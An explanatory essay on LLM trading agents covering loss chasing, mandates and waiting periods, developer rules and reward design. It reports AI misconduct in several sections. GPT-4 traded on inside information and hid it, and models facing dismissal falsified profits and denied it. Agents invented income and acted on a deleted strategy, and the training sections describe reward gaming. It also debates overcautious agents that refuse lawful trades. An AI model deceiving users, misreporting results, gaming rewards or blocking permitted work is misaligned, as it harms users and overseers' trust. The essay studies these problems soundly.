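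In a second game, the models chose each round between a safe exit and three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt asked a model to set its own target, about 36% of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 19% when it did not. Models that set their own target also chose the most variable gamble more often, and they raised the target during play in almost half the games. Telling the models to maximise the reward made no difference by itself.

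Telling an agent to "get back to $10,000" is risky because it gives the agent the same reason to keep going as the models in the experiment had. Those models set their own targets, though, so a target from the user may work differently. In the slot machine game, an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between chosen and fixed bets in every model that showed a gap, while an instruction to maximise the final balance, which is closer to "grow the money", did not.

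### Evidence from newer models

The models in the gambling study are several generations behind those Robinhood offers, and the two tested in the most detail are very small. Evidence from newer agents is more reassuring but less direct.

Naja and colleagues examined 2,627 trades by Hygentra's four agents between February and August 2026. Before each trade, the agent declared a stop price. For three of the agents, the typical distance to the stop was the same after a win, a loss or two losses in a row, and for the fourth it narrowed after losses. None of them traded more often after losing. The agents could look up their earlier results, so they had the information needed to chase losses.

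The distance to a stop-loss doesn't measure position size, so an agent that doubled its position and kept the same stop would pass this test while doubling its risk. Hygentra, which sells trading agents, also set each agent's risk rules in advance, and 82% of the trades were simulated.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) measured risk more directly. It covers thousands of trades in leveraged crypto contracts by agents that the research group DXRG ran for users, mostly in practice accounts that started with $10,000. Each step up on the user's five-level risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and nothing else measured, including recent profit or loss, had a comparable effect. But the agents' typical leverage was five to one in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, so the lack of loss chasing doesn't show that they were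 prudent.

Newer models are not necessarily more cautious. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared successive OpenAI models in a gambling task and found that the newer ones took more risks. They also gave less weight to a loss than to an equal gain.

### Failing projects and losing shares

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. This resembles loss chasing, but the person is sticking with one choice and may not be raising the overall risk.

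*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports four experiments on o4-mini, an OpenAI model. In the first, the model played a finance executive who invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions and later had another $20 million to divide between them. When its chosen division had done badly, the model gave that division an average of only $4.65 million. When a predecessor had made the bad choice, it gave an average of $5.18 million. People in the classic version of this experiment instead invest most in failures they are responsible for.

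In the second experiment, the model advised another executive and supported none of the 500 proposals to put more into a failing division. These two experiments account for 4,000 of the 6,500 trials.

The third experiment had two copies of the model discuss the decision. They escalated in 46% of trials when one copy had the final say and in 99% when the two decided as equals. However, the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports one division's average share as 46.2% and 99.2% in two groups of nearly equal size, but as 48.7% for both together, when the combined average should be about 73%. This casts doubt on the 99% figure, which would otherwise be alarming for anyone who has several agents manage one account.

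In the fourth experiment, the model played an executive who had supported a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay, and owned stock options tied to the division. In 97% of trials, the model gave the division at least 60% of a $50 million budget. This result is hard to interpret because the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division, regardless of any attachment to past spending. The experiment also had no comparison group without these pressures.

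Tests of simpler sunk-cost questions mostly agree with the first two experiments. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that past spending had no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whereas it raises the rate at which people continue by about 35 percentage points. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev declined to invest in all 2,000 answers to a standard question. Mentioning past spending raised the probability Jev assigned to investing by 5 to 9 points, which was too little to change its decision. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects.

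Evidence suggests that language-model agents show the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents based on 14 models trade a share with one another for 20 rounds. An agent was more likely to sell when the price was above the average it had paid. This was true even when the researchers controlled for the agent's own price forecasts, so the agents were not selling only because they expected the price to fall.

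The study's design weakens this result because it counted the agents' starting shares as bought at 14, which was also what a share was worth given its dividends and the interest on cash. For an agent that had bought no more shares, any price above the purchase price was also above the share's value, so selling was sensible. The price forecasts may account for some of this, but an agent can expect the price to rise and still know that it is too high.

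Hygentra's agents held winning trades longer than losing ones, the opposite of the disposition effect. Their exit rules would produce this pattern, because a stop closes a losing trade early and leaves a winning one open. A user who worries about the disposition effect can therefore write exit rules before the agent buys anything.

### Why the results differ

Whether a model chases losses depends a lot on how often it can choose. With the slot machine, it could choose a new stake after every loss, while a sunk-cost question requires only one decision. In Hygentra's and DXRG's agents, user settings or the company's rules did much to limit risk. The findings are therefore compatible, since a model might never chase losses under fixed rules but still do so when it can set every stake.

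The role given in the prompt can also affect how an agent takes risks. In the persona study mentioned earlier, GPT-4.1 bet differently at a slot machine depending on the finances and goals of its assigned persona. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, told some simulated traders to be averse to losses, and in all four models tested these traders were more likely to keep a losing trading style. Because the researchers specified that trait, the result is not evidence of a built-in bias. But a user who tells an agent to trade like a legendary speculator may also get traits of that character that they did not want.

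A model may also recognise a famous experiment and respond differently because of it. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B never followed an obviously wrong group when the prompt described an ordinary task, but did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the classic conformity experiment. A model that has read about sunk costs might similarly give the standard answer to a textbook question but behave differently in a brokerage account. Recognition is unlikely to fully explain the absence of a sunk-cost effect, because Bose found none in newly invented problems either.

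This evidence suggests that current models do not consistently chase losses, but are more likely to when they have a recovery target and can choose their own stakes. A matched-history test, which gives a model the same account after gains and after losses, would answer the question better than any of these studies.

### Hiding losses under pressure

Pressure to perform can lead a model to break rules and then hide what it did. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer et al., 2023), GPT-4 played a trader at a simulated firm and received inside information about a company. It traded on the tip even though management disapproved of insider trading, then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

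GPT-4 is now very old, but later models have done similar things. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models were told in the prompt that continued losses would lead to their dismissal, and then prepared a company's financial reports. All four reported correctly for the two profitable years, but each sometimes reported a false profit for the three years with losses. When the researchers asked about the changes and pointed to the evidence, three of the four denied making any.

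Few users will threaten to dismiss an agent, although some may write that they will switch to another if it loses money again. Ordinary performance targets can also lead an agent to break rules. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where pressure to meet a target could lead the agent to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models had rates of 25% or more. The 0% result suggests that models can avoid such violations, at least in these scenarios.

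More pressure does not always make a large difference. In *EAIR* (2026), groups of agents could pay customers compensation up to a shared limit of $40 a quarter. Their combined payments exceeded the limit in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups exceeded the shared limit even though each payment was within the individual agent's own limit.

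An agent can misreport its results even without pressure. Barton and colleagues found that agents invented income from funding payments, which traders in these contracts normally make to one another, although the practice accounts never paid any. The researchers therefore calculated profits directly from the trades. Users should likewise rely on the broker's figures instead of the agent's.

### A request at 2 a.m.

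Suppose the car buyer's account has fallen to $8,488 and the agent has stopped buying, as the mandate requires. At 2 a.m. the user writes, "Lift the limit and win it back." Such requests are probably common. Naja and colleagues list revenge trades, made to win back a loss, among the habits that cost human traders money.

Getting back to $10,000 takes a gain of 18%. If the agent has no trades that make money on average, its chance of reaching $10,000 before the account falls to some floor F is at most

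(8,488 − F) / (10,000 − F).

With a floor of $7,000, the least the user needs for the cheaper car, the chance of recovering the loss is about 50%. If the user is willing to lose everything, it rises to about 85%. This high success rate helps explain why chasing losses is so tempting. But in the other 15% of cases the user loses the remaining $8,488, which cancels out the gains, much as with a martingale.

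The user set the limit for exactly this situation, at a time when they could think calmly. The agent could still obey the new instruction, because the money belongs to the user, who may have a good reason to lift the limit, such as a bonus that makes a larger loss affordable. But the instruction sets no new limit, and lifting the old one does not authorise options or borrowing, which the mandate excludes. Without them, the agent has no quick way to make 18%.

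Refusing would protect the money for the night, but the agent has no authority to hold the user to the limit permanently. The user could also trade by hand in the broker's app or connect another agent that has no limit. And if the user really has received a bonus, refusing would be wrong.

A waiting period that the user agreed to in advance avoids most of these problems. The written mandate could include this rule:

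> A request to raise my loss limit takes effect after 24 hours, and only if I then confirm it and give a new limit in dollars. A request to lower the limit, stop trading or withdraw money takes effect at once.

The agent would tell the user when they can confirm the change, without lecturing them. Until then, it would not place any trade that adds risk. If the user says nothing the next day, the old limit stays. Any change to the waiting period should also take 24 hours, because otherwise the user could remove the waiting period at 2 a.m. as well.

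The broker's software should run the timer, because an agent might lose track of the rule or keep acting on a request that the user has withdrawn. One of DXRG's agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

If prices recover during the 24-hour wait, the user still gains on the stock fund they already own. It is now worth $2,688, so a 5% overnight rise would earn them $134. They would miss only the gain on whatever extra they would have bought, which is $100 on another $2,000, and they are just as likely to avoid a similar loss.

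A more serious objection is that the user who agreed to the rule has no better claim to the money than the same user writing at 2 a.m. This would be hard to answer if the rule blocked the request permanently, but a delay leaves the decision with the user, who can still raise the limit the next day. A longer wait, such as a week, would give more protection but push more people to trade elsewhere, so 24 hours seems a reasonable compromise. The choice of 24 hours is a judgement, because the experiments described here tested models and not how users respond to a delay.

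If the user never agreed to a waiting period, the agent should not impose one. It should explain the odds, ask for a new limit in dollars, and suggest deciding in the morning. If the user insists and gives a figure, the agent should accept the new limit but keep choosing trades by the rest of the mandate. It should not adopt "win it back" as a goal. If the messages suggest that the user is in distress or can't stop gambling, the agent should place no new trades and suggest talking to someone they trust or to a gambling helpline.

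### Reporting a loss

The way an agent reports a loss can encourage or discourage chasing. "We're only 18% away from breaking even" sets the deposit as the reference point and makes the next trade sound like unfinished business. It also leaves out the loss in dollars. A better report for the car buyer would be:

> Your broker values your account at $8,488, which is $1,512 less than you deposited and below the $8,500 at which you asked me to stop. The stock fund fell 36%, while the bonds and cash held their value. I had planned for stocks to fall by up to 35%, so I underestimated the risk. You still have $1,488 more than you need for the cheaper car. I have cancelled the pending purchases and will buy nothing more until you reply. You can keep the current holdings, move some of the stock fund into bonds, or withdraw money.

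The message includes the agent's mistake, which the user needs to know before deciding how much to trust the next plan. It also relates the loss to what the money is for. It does not call the fall temporary, because the agent doesn't know whether it is, and it does not propose a trade to recover the $1,512. If the user later asks for ideas, the agent should suggest only what it would suggest to someone who had just deposited $8,488, except where tax makes a difference.

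The agent should report losses as promptly as gains and in the same format. If it sends a message after every good day but mentions bad days only in the monthly summary, the user will think the account is doing better than it is, even if every message is accurate.

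## Writing the agent's conduct into rules

Somebody has to write down the waiting period, the loss limit and the duty to report losses promptly. These rules can go in the developer's published rules for the model, the user's mandate, or the limits in the broker's software.

The rules for an agent need to be set in more than one place, as options trading shows. An AI developer can't sensibly forbid its models to trade options, because some users trade them competently. A user can tell the agent not to trade them, but the model may misread or lose that instruction. The broker can turn off options trading for the account, which blocks any options order the model tries to place.

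A rule belongs in the broker's software if a program can check it, in the user's mandate if it depends on the user, and in the developer's rules if it should hold for everyone. The broker's software can test only what it can calculate from the order and the account, so it can't detect that a chipmaker fund is a poor choice for someone saving for a car. The user can state that goal in the mandate, but can't foresee every event or authorise an illegal trade. The developer can tell the model how to treat any mandate, for example to ask the user when it is unclear, but doesn't know what each user is saving for.

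### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document of rules (OpenAI, 2025), ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from the company that built the product, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context can override. If two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one.

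This ranking is awkward for trading because, when a broker builds an agent into its own app, the broker's instructions outrank the customer's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant correctly steers a customer away from competitors' products. A brokerage agent that steered customers towards funds that pay the broker would breach the duty of loyalty that a human manager owes. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue goals that no applicable instruction gives them, but a broker could instruct the agent to favour those funds.

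The ranking also gives users no secure way to hold themselves to a rule they set earlier. The $8,500 limit and the message "Lift the limit and win it back" both come from the user, so the agent would normally follow the later one. A later message would normally override the waiting period too, unless the broker's software or the product's own instructions support it.

OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes*, last updated in August 2026, list no later changes to these rules apart from unspecified small edits. The rules require the agent and the user to share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must pause. The agent then keeps to this scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the car buyer's agent becomes convinced that gold will rise, it can suggest adding gold to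 the mandate, but it can't buy any.

OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as `allowed_tools`, `latest_time` and `max_cost`. Its example is a business trip with a budget of $4,000 and a day to finish the bookings. These fields suit a trip better than a portfolio. The $4,800 that the car buyer puts into bonds is not a cost in the way a hotel bill is. Selling an uncovered call brings in cash, so a cost limit would not control its risk. A trading agent's record therefore also needs a field for the possible loss.

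Every scope must also expire at a set time, after which the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. This pause is harmless for someone who holds a stock fund, but it could leave nobody watching a position held with borrowed money. The agent should therefore close any such position before the scope expires.

OpenAI tells agents to prefer reversible steps, try a dry run first, and record what they did. When the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. In a liquid market, the agent can sell almost anything it has bought within seconds, but selling doesn't recover any money lost in between. When trading, it should therefore apply this rule mainly by limiting the size of its positions.

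*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, generally relies on the model's judgement more than on rules, explaining what matters and letting the model weigh it. It says Claude should consider what the user asks for, the goal behind the request, the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and the user's long-term wellbeing. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way.

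They also list the faults of an overcautious model, including poor answers to financial questions, needless check-ins during simple tasks, and doing a watered-down version of a task without saying why. For example, an agent told to buy $3,000 of a fund might quietly buy only $1,500. But Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. It is hard to say whether a lawful trade that could cost the user their savings would count as such harm.

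Neither company promises that its models follow these documents perfectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

### The mandate as a file

A broker's software can't enforce a mandate written in plain English, so someone has to convert it into fields, much as OpenPM converted the word "conservative" into limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that does this for trading and keeps the fields up to date.

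The user first declares a ceiling, A, on what the agent may do. It covers the permitted actions and products, the maximum order value and exposure, whether the agent may borrow, which orders need approval, and when the permission ends. The software blocks any consequential action not listed in A. If the user has not authorised borrowing, the agent can't use credit even if the broker offers it.

What the agent may do at a given moment, Aₜ, can be narrower than the ceiling but never wider:

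Aₜ ⪯ A.

Aₜ depends on the evidence that the agent can be trusted. Each piece of evidence must be valid, meaning genuine and not out of date, and must apply to current conditions. If someone tested an agent only in calm markets and prices then start to swing violently, the test result is still valid but no longer applies. In Shajari's example, the agent then loses permission to trade live and may only propose practice orders under $1,000 for a person to approve. If markets calm down, the software can restore the wider authority.

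Each change to the agent's authority, Aₜ, gets a new number. If the agent queues an order under number 41 and its authority then shrinks under number 42, the software rejects the order. This would matter if a user lowered a limit in the evening while a purchase was waiting for the market to open.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker, and the prototype blocked unlisted actions and outdated orders as intended. The tests show that it follows its own rules in one setting, but not that it would reduce a customer's losses or could stop an order that a real broker has already accepted.

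The car buyer's mandate could look like this in a similar form:

```
purpose:             car in about three years; repairs before then
products:            broad stock fund; short-term government bond fund
actions:             buy, sell, cancel
borrowing:           none
max_order_value:     $4,800 per purchase
max_position_share:  stock fund 42% after any purchase
max_exposure:        account value minus $1,000
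max_daily_loss:      $300, then no purchases until next trading day
max_orders:          4 purchases a month
account_floor:       $8,500, adjusted for deposits and withdrawals;
                     then no purchases until the user replies
approval:            first purchases; sales over $1,000 in a week
raising_a_limit:     user only, after 24 hours
expires:             in six months
```

The user never mentioned a daily loss or a number of orders, so the agent proposed those two figures, and they need the user's approval like the rest. The caps on the value and number of orders apply only to purchases. If they also applied to sales, the agent might be able to sell the stock fund but not the bonds when the user wanted to leave the market.

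Suppose the agent has made the first purchases and then orders another $500 of the stock fund. The order would raise the fund from 42% to 47% of the account, and total holdings from $9,000 to $9,500. This breaks two limits, so the software rejects the order, whatever the agent's reason for it.

The file leaves out a lot, though. Two months before the user buys the car, it would still allow 42% in stocks, although a 35% fall would cost nearly $1,500 with no time to recover. If the user withdraws the $1,000 for repairs, the reserve has served its purpose, but `max_exposure` would still stop the agent from reinvesting a payment from the bond fund. The file would let the agent swap $1,000 between the two funds every week for no reason. It also contains nothing about the user's job, so its numbers would stay the same after a layoff.

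The `purpose` line does not fix this, because no program can check an order against it. Shajari warns that encoding a requirement does not make it a protection if the software can't reliably observe or enforce it. The line is for the model, which should read it before each order and suggest changes to the file when the numbers no longer serve the purpose.

### Which instruction comes first

The agent needs an order of precedence for cases where these sources disagree. A workable one is:

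1. the law and the broker's rules;
2. the hard limits in the mandate;
3. the user's explicit instructions, with newer ones replacing older ones;
4. the purpose that the agent infers from everything else.

The law comes first because users can't give an agent a right they don't have themselves, such as the right to manipulate a price. The broker's rules are on the list because the broker can refuse any order, and an agent that looks for a way around a refusal is dangerous whatever its motive. "Rules" here means only restrictions. A broker may forbid its in-app agent to trade options, but the list should not include a preference for funds that pay the broker, even though OpenAI's ranking seems to allow one.

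Putting hard limits above explicit instructions is harder to defend, since both come from the same person. But a limit is meant to hold even when the user or the agent wants to break it, and it couldn't if any order overrode it. The user can still change the limit, but that is a separate decision from placing an order. If the car buyer writes "Buy $2,000 more of the stock fund", the agent should reply that this would exceed the 42% cap and ask whether the user wants to change the cap.

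Explicit instructions come before inferred purpose because the agent can be wrong about the purpose, and the user knows things that the agent doesn't. If inferred purpose came first, an agent could justify almost any trade as what the user really wanted. The agent still relies on inferred purpose for most daily decisions, because no explicit instruction covers them. Inferred purpose also helps it notice mistakes in instructions. If someone who owns 42 shares writes "sell 420", the agent should check what they meant before it places an order.

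### A user who sells in a panic

Suppose stocks fall 25% in a week. The car buyer's stock fund drops from $4,200 to $3,150, which brings the account down to $8,950, still $450 above the limit. The user writes, "Sell everything. I can't watch this."

The law and the broker allow the sale, no hard limit blocks it, and the user explicitly instructed it. Only the inferred purpose weighs against selling, because the plan allowed for a 35% fall and the user doesn't need the money for years. Purpose ranks last, so the agent should sell.

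The file requires approval for a sale of this size, which gives the agent one chance to put the facts in front of the user:

> I can sell both funds now for about $7,950, leaving you with $8,950 in cash. The plan allowed for stocks to fall by 35%, and so far they have fallen 25%. Selling would mean missing a $1,050 gain if the stock fund returns to its old price, but avoiding a further $1,050 loss if it falls to half that price. The bonds have held their value, so you could sell only the stock fund. Which would you like?

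If the user answers "both", the agent sells both immediately and doesn't raise the matter again. It should not sell half, or wait until the afternoon hoping for a better price. The 24-hour wait does not apply, because the sale reduces risk.

The agent then has to update the mandate. Otherwise, the next time it runs, it may buy everything back because it finds $8,950 in cash and a plan to hold stocks and bonds. It should therefore treat the user's message as blocking all purchases until the user agrees to a new plan.

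The same order of precedence gives a different result if the user panics and wants to buy instead of sell, writing, "Put everything in Halden." The mandate doesn't permit individual shares, so the user has to change it, wait 24 hours and confirm. The rules deliberately let the user leave the market in a minute but require a day's wait before taking much more risk. After a mistaken sale, the user still has $8,950 in cash and has missed some gains, while a mistaken bet on one company could lose the whole amount.

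### Protecting users or obeying them

Many people would find even this much resistance annoying. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, has complained that models sometimes "fight you".

There are good reasons for the agent to follow the user's orders. The money belongs to the user, and a broker's ordinary app already lets them sell in a panic. The user may also know about a hospital bill, a new job or an inheritance that the agent can't see from the account and messages. A model that refuses to sell in a crash could do far more harm than one that obeys a foolish order, especially if it refuses millions of users on the same day. Its caution may only be a product of its training, since different models give different answers to the same risk questionnaire. And a user who loses patience can connect a more obedient agent with no limits.

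The case for protection starts from the user's wish for help with decisions, since someone who only wanted orders carried out already had an app with a buy button. The user also wrote the mandate while calm, so an agent that drops it at the first angry message breaks one instruction to obey another. A human manager who silently carried out a ruinous order would hardly have met the duties of care and candor. Agents also remove obstacles that used to protect people. A user trading by hand at 2 a.m. has to find each product and enter each order, and may give up after three, but one sentence to an agent can produce forty trades. Obedience is also not a neutral policy for a broker like Robinhood, which earns money when its customers trade.

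Much of the disagreement comes from using "fighting" for several kinds of conduct. A model is fighting the user when it refuses a lawful trade the user can afford or repeats a warning the user has already read, and Tenev is right to object to that. Asking whether "100 of Ford" means shares or dollars is part of the model's job. So is applying a limit the user chose, although it may feel much the same to the user at the time.

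Askell and Carlsmith suggest a useful test in which the model imagines two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI and the other about preachy, paternalistic AI, and asks whether either would have a story. The first could write about an agent that put a retiree's savings into options after a single message, and the second about one that refused to let a customer sell in a falling market. An agent that sends a customer one clear message about a panic sale and then promptly carries out the order should give neither reporter a story.

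So the agent should protect the user mainly by informing them and applying limits they agreed to, and leave the final decision to them. Some users will still read the facts, wait the 24 hours, confirm, and lose everything on Halden. But an agent with the power to prevent that could also block users who have good reasons for the same trade.

The agent should probably refuse a trade that could lose more than the account holds, such as selling an uncovered call, unless the user has shown that they understand the possible loss and could pay it.

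### Rules, judgement and defaults

The order of precedence does not determine how much of the mandate should be fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith, who generally favour judgement, think firm rules make the most sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

A loss limit meets all three conditions. A breach can cost the user money they need, models that choose their own stakes can gamble badly after a loss, and a desperate user or a false news report could lead a flexible agent to keep trading when it should stop. Choosing between two similar index funds meets none of the conditions, and neither does deciding how to respond when a user mentions being laid off. In the layoff case, a fixed rule would probably do harm.

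OpenAI argues for explicit rules on different grounds. It says that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make, and that people have nothing specific to debate or correct if the only rule is "be helpful and safe". This applies strongly to trading, where a user can object to a stated figure of $8,500 but not to an agent's private sense of what is prudent. OpenAI also accepts that rules won't capture everything, and lists avoiding bad surprises among the skills that will matter more as agents become more independent. In practice the two companies' positions are closer than they look, and both suit an agent that exercises judgement inside limits it can't change.

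Most users will probably keep the default settings, so it matters who chooses them. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not the customer. The broker knows the account and the products, but earns more when customers trade more. A regulator has neither problem, but US regulators have so far set no defaults for customers' own agents.

The broker should therefore set the defaults for products and approvals, and these should be cautious, with options and borrowing switched off and approval switched on. Robinhood's in-app agent already has approval on by default. A regulator could require cautious defaults of every broker, so that none is tempted to compete by being lax. The developer should set the defaults for conduct, such as asking when a mandate is unclear. Nobody should set a default loss limit, because any figure would be wrong for many people and users might take it for advice.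 The software should not trade until the user has entered a limit.

OpenAI distinguishes defaults that context alone can override, such as the tone of a reply, from defaults that change only on explicit instruction. Defaults that limit risk should be of the second kind. If a user jokes about betting it all on Halden, the agent can joke back, but it should not change its list of permitted products.

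## Training an agent to keep to the mandate

A published rule affects an agent only if the model tends to follow it, and developers produce that tendency mainly through training.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on requests paired with good replies, which makes similar replies more likely. They can also train it on preferences, by showing it a better and a worse reply to the same request, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies or orders, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes conduct that earns high rewards more likely.

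One common form of reinforcement learning compares a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward R gets the advantage

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model to pick stocks, with eight attempts per task.

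### Why rewarding profit teaches risk-taking

Suppose a developer trains an agent on simulated months with a $10,000 account and sets the reward equal to each month's profit. The agent can hold a steady fund or sell options.

| Strategy | 99 months in 100 | 1 month in 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fund | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 |
| Selling options | +$120 | −$10,000 | +$19 |

Selling options earns less on average but does better in 99% of months. If training covers 50 months, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them includes a crash, in which case the options strategy looks better every month. A user who ran it for three years would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

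More data may not help, because of how the advantage is calculated. Suppose half the attempts in each group sell options and half choose the fund. In an ordinary month, selling options gets an advantage of +1 and the fund gets −1. In the crash month the signs swap but the sizes stay the same, so losing $10,000 counts no more than missing out on $70. Over 100 months with one crash, selling options gets +1 ninety-nine times and −1 once.

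Not dividing by the standard deviation would fix this, given enough months of data. But if the options brought in $160 a month instead of $120, they would average $58, and a reward for profit would favour them even with unlimited data.

Rewarding profit had other drawbacks in Sun and colleagues' experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a year of Chinese market news and rewarded it for beating the market over the next ten days. In the following four months, its Chinese portfolio returned 37.6%, compared with 32.6% for the untrained model. But its rate of invented claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%, and on US stocks it returned 12.6%, compared with 16.9% for the untrained model. Both markets rose during the test, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the model would act in a crash.

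Sun and colleagues also tried adding a score, s, for how well the evidence, the reasoning and the decision agreed. Multiplying the return by s backfired, because a low s shrinks the penalty for a loss. A 10% loss becomes a penalty of 9 points if s is 0.9 but only 2 if s is 0.2. The average score was lower on losing picks (0.58) than on profitable ones (0.71), although weak reasoning may also have caused some of the losses. A corrected formula, which multiplies losses by 2 − s, nearly eliminated invented claims on Chinese stocks. On US stocks, the resulting model returned 15.3%, still less than the untrained one.

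### Penalising drawdown

A developer can subtract a penalty for drawdown from the return. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) uses the daily reward

rₜ = λ(Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁)/W₀ − α[(Mₜ − Wₜ)/Mₜ]²,

where W is the account's value and M its highest value so far. The paper sets λ to 0.0001 and α to 0.1. Taken literally, a 1% gain then adds 0.000001, while a 10% drawdown costs 0.001 every day it lasts, a thousand times as much. An agent could do well on this reward by holding cash.

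The daily penalty also continues after the agent sells everything, which gives the agent a reason to keep trading to get the account back to its peak. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) avoids this by penalising only new falls. Neither version penalises the options strategy in a month without a crash, because the account has no drawdown.

Sometimes never trading really is the best way to earn the reward. *AllocFlow* (2026) proves this for a reward of the form

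J(w) = μw − κ|w| − Ψ(w),

where w is the size of the position, μ its expected return, κ the trading cost and Ψ a penalty for risk. If μ is no larger than κ, the best w is zero. Suppose a stock fund should earn 0.03% a day and costs 0.05% to buy. A reward that covers only one day teaches the agent never to buy it, although a three-year investor would recover the cost in two days. And once every attempt in a group holds cash, all the advantages are zero, so nothing in that group's rewards pushes the agent back towards trading.

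Simulated market makers, which quote prices to both buyers and sellers, have learned to avoid trading. In *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), they rarely traded, and a penalty for holding shares made them trade even less. None of the strategies they learned made money, so staying out was a sensible response to the reward. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), by contrast, the agent without a penalty got stuck at zero profit, and one with a penalty for large holdings and low cash did better.

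*Trading-R1* (2025) penalises "hold" when the price then moves a lot. This discourages an agent from always holding, but it also penalises the agent for missing moves it could not have predicted.

### Rewarding a concave utility

A concave utility counts each extra dollar for less than the one before, so a large loss outweighs an equal gain. One example is

u(W) = −e^(−aW),

where W is final wealth and a larger a means more caution. If stocks return 7% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 16%, an agent with this utility puts about 0.07/(a × 0.16²) dollars in stocks. To match the car buyer's $4,200, a has to be about 0.00065. A month of selling options is then as bad as a certain loss of about $3,100.

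This utility also removes any reason to chase losses. An earlier loss multiplies the utility of every possible result by the same factor, so the agent makes the same choice after a loss as after a gain. But for the same reason it does not become more careful as the account approaches $8,500, so the loss limit has to be separate.

An agent can game this reward by selling options that expire after the training episode ends, so that the reward includes the income but not the eventual loss. The utility also can't penalise a crash that never occurs in training. If *a* is too high, the agent barely invests. With *a* at 0.01, it would put only about $270 in stocks, however large the account.

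### Scoring compliance

A compliance score ignores profit:

C = situations handled as the mandate requires / all situations.

If the score counts only orders, an agent that never trades can't fail. In the LiveMACE trading test, Zhao and colleagues found that Grok-4.20 was less exposed to rule violations partly because it opened fewer positions. The score should therefore also count purchases the agent should have made and questions it should have answered.

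An agent could also persuade the user to loosen the mandate and then comply with the looser version, so the score should penalise unprompted suggestions to raise a limit. The score should also depend on the agent's orders instead of the account's value. If the agent lost points for every day the account was below $8,500, it would have a reason to gamble at $8,400 to get back above that level.

A compliance score can include the largest possible loss on an option, which software can calculate from the option's terms. The options strategy then fails the compliance check in all 100 months, so the training data doesn't need to include a crash.

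For the same reason, profit is a poor way to choose between versions of an agent. In the simulated market of *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), an agent that could put at most 20% in one position returned 24%, and one with a 50% cap returned 46%. With the risk checks switched off, the return was 47%, so a developer who kept the most profitable version would remove the limits.

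The developer should mainly reward the agent for complying with the mandate, which includes making the trades it calls for. Profit should only help the agent choose between actions that comply, and the developer should measure profit over many simulated markets.

### Cases to train on

Training data for vague requests should come in pairs. In one example, the user writes only "invest my $10,000", and the best reply asks what the money is for. In the other, the user has already said what the money is for, and the best reply proposes a portfolio. Without the second example, the model could learn to question every user.

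For loss limits, the data should include cases where breaking the limit would have made money. Suppose the account is at $8,480, the agent buys nothing, and stocks rise 12% the next week. The agent should still get full marks, and the easiest way to ensure this is to grade its decision before looking at the later prices.

To train an agent not to chase losses, a developer could use pairs of accounts that differ only in their past results. For example, two accounts could each hold $9,000 in the same funds, with the same needs and the same limit in dollars, but one user deposited $10,000 and the other $8,600. The agent should propose the same trades for both. The matched-history test uses the same idea, so the developer must keep the test cases out of the training data.

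Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, suits such pairs. For trading, the cue would be the earlier loss. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) reports that training Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, on its own responses, made it less likely to adopt users' mistaken beliefs.

However, an earlier loss is sometimes relevant, for example to tax or to judging whether a strategy works. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four versions of the method on two small models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. Hints that pointed to the right answer lost about as much influence as misleading ones. The training also worked less well when hints appeared later in the prompt than they had during training.

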